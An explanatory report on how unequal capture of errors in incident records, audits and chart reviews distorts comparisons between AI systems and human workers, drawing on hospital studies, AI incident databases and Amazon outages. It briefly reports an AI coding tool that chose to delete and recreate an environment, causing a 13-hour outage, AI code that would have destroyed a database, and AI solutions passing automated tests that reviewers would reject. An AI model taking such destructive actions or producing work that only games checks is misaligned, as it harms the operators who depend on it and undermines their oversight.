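# How unequal recording of AI and human errors distorts oversight and deployment decisions

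## What does it mean for one worker's errors to be more visible than another's?

Hospitals, road agencies and software companies now use AI systems for work that people also do, and they often compare the two by counting the mistakes recorded in sources such as crash reports, incident files, audits and complaints. No such record includes every mistake, and it may include a larger share of one side's mistakes than of the other's. The comparison can then be wrong even if every entry is accurate, because the count depends on both how often each side makes mistakes and how often someone notices and records them.

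The death of KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District, shows the problem on a small scale. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, the cat was run over by a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Two public collections of AI failures list the event. Editors compile one, the AI Incident Database, from news stories that contributors send in. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the other. The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025) classes the death as an AI incident because it harmed a community and a shop's property. KQED (2025) reported that, within about a week of the death, a city supervisor was asking the state to let counties vote on whether robotaxis may operate.

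Cats killed by human drivers leave almost no public record. San Francisco does not track how many animals cars kill, according to *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), a New York Times article copied in the AI Incident Database. A spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency put the number in the hundreds each year. The agency's cooler held 12 cats that cars had probably hit in recent weeks, and none seemed to have received press coverage.

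We can't tell from this whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at avoiding cats. Human drivers cover far more miles in the city than Waymo's fleet, so they would kill more cats even if they drove better. The car may also have a real weakness here. Video of the event shows a woman crouching by a front tyre to coax the cat out just before the car pulls away, and the robotics professor Missy Cummings told Mission Local (2025) that a human driver would likely have seen the animal go under. A comparison of human deaths is more useful, because the city records them much better than cat deaths. According to the Times article, human drivers killed 43 people in the previous year and Waymos killed none.

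### Rates, capture and exposure

The quantity that matters in such a comparison is the true error rate, the share of tasks in which a worker made an error, whether or not anyone noticed. What an organisation usually has is the recorded error rate, the share of tasks for which an error stands in the record it uses. The capture probability connects them: it is the chance that an error, once made, ends up in the record. A record may also contain false flags, entries for errors that were not errors. Leaving false flags aside,

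recorded error rate = true error rate × capture probability.

Writing this line once for the AI and once for the people, and dividing the one by the other, gives

recorded AI rate ÷ recorded human rate = (true AI rate ÷ true human rate) × (AI capture probability ÷ human capture probability).

The last factor, the capture ratio, has nothing to do with how well either side works.

Suppose that a group of people and an AI system each do 1,000 equally hard tasks, with at most one error per task. The people make 100 errors, of which 30 are recorded. The AI makes 60, of which 54 are recorded. The AI's true error rate is 40% lower than the people's (6% against 10%), but its recorded rate is 1.8 times as high (5.4% against 3.0%). The formula gives the same result, because the true ratio is 0.6, the capture ratio is 90% ÷ 30% = 3, and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

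The ranking reverses when the capture ratio exceeds 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. If 30% of human errors are recorded, the AI looks worse once more than half of its own errors are recorded. Unequal capture cannot always reverse the ranking, because no capture probability exceeds 100%. If the record held more than 60 of the 100 human errors, the AI would still look better even with all 60 of its own errors recorded.

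An incomplete record can still support a correct comparison if it captures both workers' errors at the same rate. If both sides had a capture probability of 30%, the record would hold 30 human errors and 18 AI errors. Both error rates would be far too low, but the ratio would be 0.6, which is correct, and anyone choosing between the two workers would choose rightly. However, someone who sees only 54 recorded AI errors and 30 recorded human errors cannot tell whether capture was equal. If it had been 90% on both sides, the people would have made about 33 errors and the AI 60, and the AI really would be 1.8 times worse.

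The distortion can also favour the AI. Suppose the AI makes 150 errors in its 1,000 tasks, but most of them read so smoothly that nobody notices them, and only 45 are recorded. The people make 100 errors in theirs, and their colleagues catch and record 60. The AI's recorded error rate is then 25% lower than the people's, although its true rate is 50% higher.

| Case | Worker | Errors made in 1,000 tasks | Errors on record | Capture probability | Recorded rate |
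|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors more visible | People | 100 | 30 | 30% | 3.0% |
| AI errors more visible | AI | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5.4% |
| AI errors hidden | People | 100 | 60 | 60% | 6.0% |
| AI errors hidden | AI | 150 | 45 | 30% | 4.5% |

Even a low rate of false flags can inflate the number of recorded errors considerably, because correct tasks usually far outnumber faulty ones. If reviewers wrongly flagged 2% of the 940 tasks that the AI got right in the main example, they would add about 19 false entries to the 54 genuine ones.

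Both sides in the example did the same amount of work. When the amounts differ, the comparison also needs the exposure, meaning the amount of work or opportunity for error behind each count, such as miles driven, notes written or cases read. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of AI incidents mixes the tendency to report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per use. They illustrate this with people in the United States who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, by their estimate, conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. On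 these figures, harm per conversation fell by almost half while recorded incidents grew sixfold. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot on the market, and their own model gives only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per use fell.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to levels because a capture probability that stays the same from one year to the next cancels out when one year's figure is divided by the other's. In a comparison of AI with people, the capture probability cancels out only if it is the same for both.

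### The hospitals that looked harder

Medical researchers use the term detection bias for a false difference between groups that arises because someone looks harder for errors or outcomes in one of them. It is one kind of ascertainment bias, which covers every distortion caused by unequal ways of finding and counting cases.

The classic example is blood clots after surgery. Some clots cause no symptoms and are recorded only if a doctor orders a scan. By 2013 clot rates were a widely published measure of hospital quality in the United States, and pay-for-performance schemes were about to use them. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested the measure on the insurance claims of 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals, sorted into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. From the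 lowest group to the highest, scans rose from 32 to 167 per 1,000 patients, and recorded clots rose with them, from 5.0 to 13.5 per 1,000.

Hospitals with more marks of quality, such as accreditations, also had a higher recorded clot rate, at 6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8 at the hospitals with the fewest. Yet their staff gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%). A patient choosing a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to choose one that gave preventive treatment less often.

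Hospitals that scan more may simply have sicker patients, since doctors scan the patients they are worried about. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk using insurance claims, which are a crude guide to how ill someone is. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, used clinical data and more detailed risk adjustment. Scanning was still the dominant driver of a hospital's clot rate, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with that rate. Neither study is an experiment, so differences in how sick patients were may still have some effect, but that effect would have to be large to explain a 2.7-fold gap.

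More recent work on patients with severe brain injuries has found the same gradient. In the meta-analysis *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, clots were recorded in 5.5% of patients where doctors scanned only on suspicion, 15.1% where they scanned everyone on the seventh day, and 20.7% where they scanned twice a week (the last two figures each come from a single group of patients). The review also reports that routine scanning finds more clots in the legs without reducing the number that reach the lungs, so the additional finds may be mostly minor. Likewise, the record of a closely watched worker, whether AI or human, includes small slips that nobody would have written down about a less closely watched colleague. The two recorded error rates then differ in the kinds of errors they include as well as in how completely those errors are recorded.

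In *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures*, a study of patients with a broken shinbone, doctors had scanned the earlier patients for blood clots only when symptoms appeared and the later ones by protocol. The study describes the result as "a comparison of two diagnostic strategies rather than of two populations". Many comparisons of AI with people likewise compare two ways of finding errors rather than how often each worker makes them.

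### An action in a log is not yet an error

Software can log everything it does, but an action is recorded as an error only when a person or another program judges it to have been wrong. A complete log therefore doesn't guarantee a capture probability near 100%.

Waymo might never have reviewed the death of KitKat, a cat killed by one of its taxis, if bystanders had not seen it. Witnesses tried to stop the taxi, but it drove off. In the car's data, this presumably looked like an ordinary departure after picking up passengers until somebody connected it with the dead cat. Waymo confirmed the death three days later in a statement to Mission Local (2025) that began "We reviewed this".

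If nobody reads a complete log, the capture probability is zero. If a company logs every task its AI does, but reviewers open only one task in five and spot 80% of the errors in those, the capture probability is 16%, roughly half that of the people in the 1,000-task example. The log's advantage is that someone can still judge the work later. When a driver fails to look at a junction, there is no record to review afterwards.

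How much depends on the judging is visible in hospitals, which have reviewed patients' charts for harm for decades. In the usual method, hospital staff, mainly nurses, search a chart for "triggers", clues such as a readmission within 30 days, and physicians then decide whether the clue points to an injury that medical care caused or contributed to. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, pooled 54 such studies covering 194,470 admissions. The average was 30 injuries per 100 admissions, but the range in which one would expect a further study to land ran from 5.4 to 164.7. Patients and hospitals differ, and that accounts for some of the spread. So do the definition of an injury, the period under review and the reviewers' training. (Not every such injury is an error, either: some are hardly avoidable.)

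Even when workplaces share a definition of error, their counts may not be comparable. *Quality of traditional surveillance for public reporting of nosocomial bloodstream infection rates* (Lin, Hota and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of counting infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. Infection-control staff at 20 intensive care units in four medical centres had counted cases under the national definitions, and a computer algorithm then counted cases in the same units under an adaptation of those definitions. The staff's median rate was 3.3 infections per 1,000 days of line use, and the algorithm's was 9.0. The centre with the lowest rate by the staff's count (2.4) had the highest by the algorithm's (12.6).

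In this real case, the ranking was reversed. The algorithm applied one review standard (the instructions, reviewers and tools that decide what counts as an error) to all four centres, which the staff evidently had not. The algorithm can still be wrong, and some of its additional cases may be false flags.

### Where errors drop out of the record

Between the moment of an error and its appearance in a public database lie several points at which it can disappear. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six stages:

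1. Detection: the harm occurs in a form that someone can notice.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of the AI.
3. Recording: someone creates a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture by the database: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The capture probability used above covers every step in the funnel, and the steps vary by source. A hospital's internal error file doesn't depend on journalists, so its funnel has fewer steps than that of a database built from news.

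Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases at these stages multiply, so modest differences grow quickly. An error with a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages has a 53% chance of surviving them all. At 80% per stage, the chance is 26%. The capture ratio between two workers who differ by that much is about 2, more than enough to reverse the ranking in the 1,000-task example.

Some AI errors are also more likely than others to pass these stages. A fatal collision that a regulator investigates passes easily. But when a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes, the error may fail at nearly every stage, because the harm is spread across many people and no single victim has the means to pursue it.

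Attribution, the decision to blame an error on the AI, its user or someone else, can move the error from one side's record to the other's. In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down. The Standard, carrying a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and traced it to Kiro, an AI coding tool that chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the outage user error, saying that an employee had misconfigured the access controls and that this could have happened with any tool or with none. It added that no customer had inquired about the interruption. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the outage as an AI incident, under *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026).

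Both accounts may be right, since an outage can require both a destructive action and a missing safeguard, but a file with room for only one cause leaves out the other.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, but Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and again attributed the incident to user error. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference had been removed by the time staff met to discuss them. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, so the removal may have been a correction.

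Reassigning an error in this way changes the difference between the two totals by two, because it lowers one and raises the other. In the 1,000-task example, attributing 12 of the AI's 54 recorded errors to the people using it would leave 42 on each side, and the AI would no longer appear to do worse, even though no one's work had changed.

Scope can matter more than all the other stages together, because a database of AI incidents excludes errors that people make without AI, which makes their capture probability zero. KitKat's death qualified for the OECD's monitor because an AI system was driving and the monitor's definition of harm extends to property and communities. The deaths of the 12 cats in the animal control agency's cooler could not have qualified if people were driving, however many witnesses there were.

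## How much human error goes unrecorded?

To estimate the capture probability for human work, someone has to compare the routine record with a more thorough search of the same work by people who do not rely on that record. The share of the errors they find that also appears in the routine record is an estimate of the capture probability. Health care is a good place to look for such comparisons because hospitals keep detailed charts that an outside team can reread years later.

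### What US inspectors found in hospital charts

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice used a national sample to compare the harm found in patients' charts with the harm hospitals recorded. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers examined the charts of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008, all covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Nurses and medical coders screened the charts, and physicians then read the 420 cases that looked suspicious and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems had captured the events. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or 14%.

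Staff had failed to report even most of the gravest events, recording only 2 of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death. The unreported cases included four patients who bled to death after receiving blood thinners.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and found 299 harm events in their charts. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had missed 49% of events. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), reports that hospitals replied about 266 events and had captured 94 of them, or 35%. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The capture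 probability in this sample was therefore between 35% and 51%.

Some of this large rise from 14% is probably real, but the later audit counted events captured by any of a hospital's surveillance systems, while the earlier one covered incident reporting systems. Hospitals had flagged 54% of the 94 captured events through a review of medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring, Fierce Healthcare reported. Much of the rise may come from hospitals searching for harm themselves, in which case staff may be no more willing to report it than before.

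Both audits also asked hospitals about old cases. In the later audit, hospitals answered in 2023 about patients who had left in 2018, which may explain why so many answers were unclear. In 2012 the inspectors warned that the two-year delay, worries about liability and poor record-keeping could have made capture look lower than it was.

A bigger difficulty is that many of these harms did not result from errors. The inspectors judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the 2018 events. If every event that hospitals captured had been preventable, they would have captured roughly 80% of the preventable ones. That assumption is extreme, and the real figure could as easily be below 35%, so the share of harms captured cannot be used as an estimate of the share of errors captured. These chart reviews also leave out mistakes that did no harm, which staff have even less reason to report.

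Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported 5 of those. They also volunteered 7 that no rule covered. In total, they reported 12 of the 266 events externally, or under 5%, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which federal law protects. A researcher who estimated hospital harm from those external reports would see only about an eighth of the events the hospitals had captured.

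### Chart searches against voluntary reports

The 2012 audit used a modified form of the Global Trigger Tool, a widely used method of searching patient charts for triggers. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared the tool with voluntary reporting and an automated screen of discharge codes at three large US hospitals. Across 795 patients, the three methods found 393 harm events in total. The trigger tool found 354, the discharge code screen 35 and the hospitals' reporting systems 4.

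Classen and colleagues chose the three hospitals because they had well-established safety programmes, outside research funding and awards for their safety work. At one of them, a physician-led team also read everything available on each patient as a check on the other methods. There, the trigger tool had identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered at least one harm event, and voluntary reporting had identified none of them.

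Similar results have come from other hospitals. Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting*, reviewed 14 studies that compared the two methods, covering 22,589 medical records at 107 institutions in six countries. Incident reports contained an average of 7.0% of the events that the trigger tool found, with a median of 3.9%. The average falls to 4.7% without one study of psychiatric inpatients, in which reports contained 37.4%. An earlier review of eight studies had found that reports contained 4%.

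These percentages can make reporting look worse than it is, because trigger-tool reviewers miss events too. In a study of cancer inpatients, the trigger tool found 79 events, of which only 2 (2.5%) also appeared in incident reports. But the reports included another 19 events that the trigger tool had missed, so staff had reported 21 of the 98 events found by either method, or 21%. Only three of the 14 studies, including this one, looked for events that the trigger tool had missed, and the numbers in the other two were tiny (2 of 4 reported events and 2 of 11).

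Reviewers also don't always agree about what they find in a chart. Eggenschwiler and colleagues cite agreement scores for the trigger tool that range from 0.34 to 0.89 and average 0.65, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The gap between chart searches and voluntary reports is still too wide for these disagreements to explain, but a figure like 4% is better read as "a small share" than as an exact, fixed value.

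### Watching the work as it happens

If a nurse gives the wrong dose without noticing, the patient's chart will probably show the right one, and no later review will find the mistake unless the patient reacts. To catch such errors, researchers follow nurses on their drug rounds, note each dose, and compare their notes with the prescriptions afterwards. They count every departure from the prescription as an error, whether or not it does harm, so this method comes closer to the true error rate than counting injuries does.

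*Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies in which observers watched nurses give drugs. It measured errors as a share of all doses that doctors had ordered plus any that nurses gave without an order. Excluding doses given at the wrong time, the median error rate in one-off surveys was 10.5%, and the middle half of the surveys ranged from 7.3% to 21.7%. In surveys that also counted doses given more than an hour early or late, the median was 25.2%. In the 18 studies whose severity ratings the reviewers could compare, most errors were minor and none was fatal. Nurses may take more care when they know someone is watching, so the everyday error rate could be higher.

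*Preventing Medication Errors* (2007), a review by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, concludes that voluntary reporting markedly underestimates how often medication errors happen. It cites a large study that compared direct observation, chart review and incident reports, and found the most errors through observation. Another observation study, of 36 hospitals and nursing facilities, found errors in 19% of doses. Bruce Gordon, a consultant on medication errors, told Drug Topics (*Despite all the talk, new study finds Rx error rate still high*) that managers elsewhere should assume the same was happening to them: "I am not seeing it because I'm not looking for it."

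### Why people leave errors out

Hospital staff can't report errors they don't know about. In 20% of the events that hospitals missed in the 2025 audit, staff could not tell the harm from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Another 4% were discovered only after the patient had gone home.

More often, staff knew what had happened but did not think it belonged in the record. They saw 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects of treatment rather than as harm. For another 16%, recording that kind of event was not standard practice at the hospital. Some hospitals tracked only events that caused serious injury or death, or that appeared on an official list, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026).

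Local definitions had the same effect in the 2012 audit. Administrators at 34 hospitals told the inspectors that they wanted staff to report every instance of harm, but none of the hospitals kept a list of events staff had to report. Staff often assumed they had to file a report only after an obvious mistake. They also stopped reporting things that happened all the time, so the record was weakest for some of the most common problems.

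Staff also fail to report some events of a type they usually report. These made up about 25% of all events in the 2012 audit, and administrators suspected that staff were short of time or thought a colleague would file the report. Had staff reported every one, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to only 38%, because most unreported events were ones that staff didn't think of as reportable. Writing up every error would also take a lot of staff time. The observation study with the 19% error rate implied about 40 potentially harmful drug errors a day in a 300-bed hospital.

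The National Academies also attribute underreporting to fear of punishment and the lack of any visible benefit from reporting. Reporting improved where hospitals stopped punishing people who reported errors, but the reports still fell far short of the true number of errors. Fear hardly appears among the reasons in the inspectors' audits, but this is weak evidence that it was absent because the explanations came through the hospitals. An administrator may not know that a nurse was afraid to file a report, or may not want to tell a federal inspector.

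Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, reads the 2025 findings as a sign that staff stay silent more because reporting seems futile than because they are afraid. The inspectors had enough information to tell what happened after 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made an improvement after 11.

### Why a capture figure does not travel

The share of human errors that gets recorded varies greatly even within one hospital, so a published figure, such as the 4% from the trigger-tool studies, can't reliably be used to scale up the errors an organisation has on file. In the 2012 audit, staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at one moment and often in plain view, while infections develop over days and staff see many of them.

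Even for falls, the share that gets reported varies by setting. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025) lists audits which found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay, and that home health agencies failed to report more than half. Severity doesn't reliably predict whether an event is reported either. In the psychiatric study that Hibbert and colleagues reviewed, incident reports included 53% of moderate and severe events, compared with 37.4% of all events. But in a Danish study of patients who had died or moved unexpectedly to intensive care, incident reports included none of the 10 fatal or life-threatening drug events.

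In the 1,000-task example, people had 30 recorded errors and the AI had actually made 60. The table applies capture probabilities from different health-care settings to those 30 recorded errors to show how much the choice of probability matters.

| Setting of the capture figure | Share in the routine record | Errors implied by 30 on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events in 14 trigger-tool studies (median) | 3.9% | 769 | Hibbert and colleagues |
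| Harm to Medicare inpatients, 2008 | 14% | 214 | HHS OIG |
| Harm to psychiatric inpatients | 37.4% | 80 | Hibbert and colleagues |
| Harm to Medicare inpatients, 2018 | 35% to 51% | 59 to 86 | HHS OIG |
| Serious falls in nursing homes | 57% | 53 | HHS OIG |

With the figure for nursing-home falls, the people would have made 53 errors and done slightly better than the AI. With the trigger-tool median, they would have made 769 and done almost 13 times worse. At the upper end of the 2018 range, they would have done about as well as the AI.

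All five figures come from health care, where reviewers can search patients' charts for errors that went unrecorded. The figures give even less guidance about drivers, who also leave many minor crashes unreported, or about programmers, whose work leaves different traces. To correct its own count of human errors, an organisation has to measure what share of those errors its record captures, for the same job and the same kinds of error. It can do this by searching for errors a second time or by planting known errors in the work and checking how many are recorded.

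## Are AI errors recorded more completely, and which ones stay hidden?

Hospital records include between a few per cent and about half of the harm that a careful search of patients' charts finds. If records of AI errors are more complete than that, AI systems will look worse compared with people than they are. Comparable searches of AI work are rare, so most of the evidence is about how AI errors get recorded and what prevents them from being recorded.

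### What makes AI errors easier to record

Software usually leaves a fuller record than people do. One team at Amazon uses an AI agent, a program that works through a task by taking a series of actions, to diagnose faults in the service behind Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data, a figure the team can give because software counts every action. After one alarm, the agent produced a diagnosis within 14 minutes, along with its evidence and the explanations it had ruled out. The engineer on call read it, decided what to do and typed one sentence. A reviewer could retrace a wrong diagnosis step by step, but would have little more than that sentence for examining an error in the engineer's judgement.

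Companies can also run automated checks over everything an AI system produces, and the more they check, the more errors they find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, warns that AI companies' published counts of banned accounts and removed content partly reflect how much each company invests in detection. Similarly, hospitals' counts of blood clots partly reflected how many patients they scanned.

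It is hard to find public examples of employers that review all of their AI's work but only a sample of their staff's. The closest case comes from Amazon's shopping business, which had a series of outages in early 2026. A Financial Times report from that March, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, cites a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, who runs the shopping site's infrastructure. Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. He listed new uses of generative AI without settled safeguards among the causes of the outages, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

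Under such a rule, someone senior reviews every AI-assisted change these engineers make and may not review their other changes. Reviewers would then find more errors in the AI-assisted code even if they ignored the AI label. But Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and it hasn't published how often anyone checks the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how unequal the checking was.

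An additional sign-off also stops some errors from causing an outage. Those errors would appear in the code review system but not in the outage log, so the rule could make AI-assisted work look worse in the first and better in the second.

### Reporting laws add little so far

Some laws require companies to report AI failures but have no equivalent for people doing the same work. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to notify national authorities promptly of serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to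 property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues say that deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must also report. Article 55 applies only to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's duties for many high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, but the postponed part, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 73 therefore probably has little to apply to until December 2027.

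| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives the report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | Probably from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | Since 2 August 2025 |
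| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control over a model | State authorities | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control over a model | State authorities | From 2027 |

These laws leave out nearly all the errors that matter when comparing AI with people in everyday work, such as a wrong line in a clinical note or a faulty change to a website. None of them requires authorities to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI as of May 2026, although a US federal order covers crashes of automated cars. Some fields require errors to be reported whether a person or an AI made them. US hospitals, for example, must report certain harms. Outside driving,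 then, reporting laws can account for very few of the AI errors now on public record.

### A public record built from news

Most of the public record of AI incidents comes from journalists and volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. Submission was voluntary and unrewarded. The most common sources were American and British news outlets, with the Guardian well ahead of the rest.

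The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish what they find, but the database has no investigators. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents by March 2025, based on 4,743 reports, mainly from the news and trade press. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58.

Novel errors are more likely to enter this record. Amazon says no customer asked about the December 2025 outage of its cost-tracking service. But when the Financial Times linked the outage to Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, two months later, the story spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a widely read technology news site, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. Such a small outage would probably not have made the news if an engineer had caused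 it without AI.

Public interest in AI brings in extra reports of its failures, but this effect may be wearing off. Trout and colleagues expect individual failures to attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suspect that this decline now far outweighs the extra reports. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of generative AI incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, while business spending on access to the leading models grew 25-fold, so recorded incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their earlier level.

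Missed incidents could explain that whole fall only if the share of incidents the database records had dropped by more than nine-tenths in two years. That seems too steep, so part of the fall probably reflects safer systems or safer use. The comparison is rough, though, because most of the incidents involve consumers, while the spending is by businesses.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection that covers only AI agents. It contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 285 are demonstrations by researchers or reports of security weaknesses, and only 5 of those involved harm to a real person or organisation. Records of human error rarely include mistakes that someone deliberately provoked to show they were possible.

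Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes. One independent research website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible than others. The registry also has no figures for exposure. It can show how agents fail, but a company that published its failures would look worse in it than one that did not.

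### How other AI errors stay hidden

Complete data on an AI system's activity can go unread for months. News emerged in 2026 that Amazon had spent $1.8 million running Anthropic's model Claude on a coding project. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nobody noticed for nearly five months. *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* (Morales, 2026) reports that the project went 860% over budget and that the waste came to light in Amazon's internal figures on AI use. Those figures had presumably been accumulating all along.

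Other errors get past people who do look for them. David Loker, a vice president at the code review company CodeRabbit, described a near miss in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). An AI assistant had written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have brought down the company's database. The error is on record because someone caught it.

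Automated checks have the same weakness. Nolan also cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of AI solutions that a prominent coding test had marked as correct. Human reviewers would have rejected half of them. A company that ran only the automated test would have recorded every task but missed those faults. Human review can catch them, but an Amazon engineer told Nolan that some colleagues had come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer reviewed its code.

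When people catch an AI error, they often just fix it. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan reports, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved them. Few of those corrections probably became incident reports, and the usual measures of an engineer's productivity, such as features shipped, don't count them either.

If nobody catches an AI's error, the person who signed off on the work may get the blame. Only 36 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry are in its category for events in which a person acted on an AI's output, and in 31 of them somebody suffered real harm. People act on AI output constantly, so these cases are probably the ones that went badly enough for someone to trace the harm to the AI.

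Companies also keep their own findings private. In 2023 the AI Incident Database began inviting developers and deployers to respond to incidents, but Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have a response. Employers are no more willing to publicise their employees' mistakes, so secrecy doesn't by itself make AI look better than people. But secrecy does limit outsiders mainly to the errors that a victim, a journalist or a researcher can discover without the company's help.

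### What companies tell investors

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) tested how far this requirement makes AI harms public. The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could see whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

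In 950 cases (50%), the company did not disclose the type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 only afterwards. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%), so anyone counting AI failures from company filings would have missed nearly all of those already in the public databases.

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. The filings covered the risk behind 67% of system failures, which include malfunctions, false output and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the press. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the type of risk behind an incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type behind changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to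 80%.

The share of AI incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test is lenient, because a general warning that a company's AI may produce inaccurate output counts as disclosure for any later incident of that type. The sample also includes only incidents that became public, so it can't show how many did not.

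The study also lacks a comparison with human errors, since securities filings don't list employees' mistakes. It shows which AI harms companies are willing to disclose, but not whether they are more open about AI's mistakes than about their employees'.

### One outage, two possible culprits

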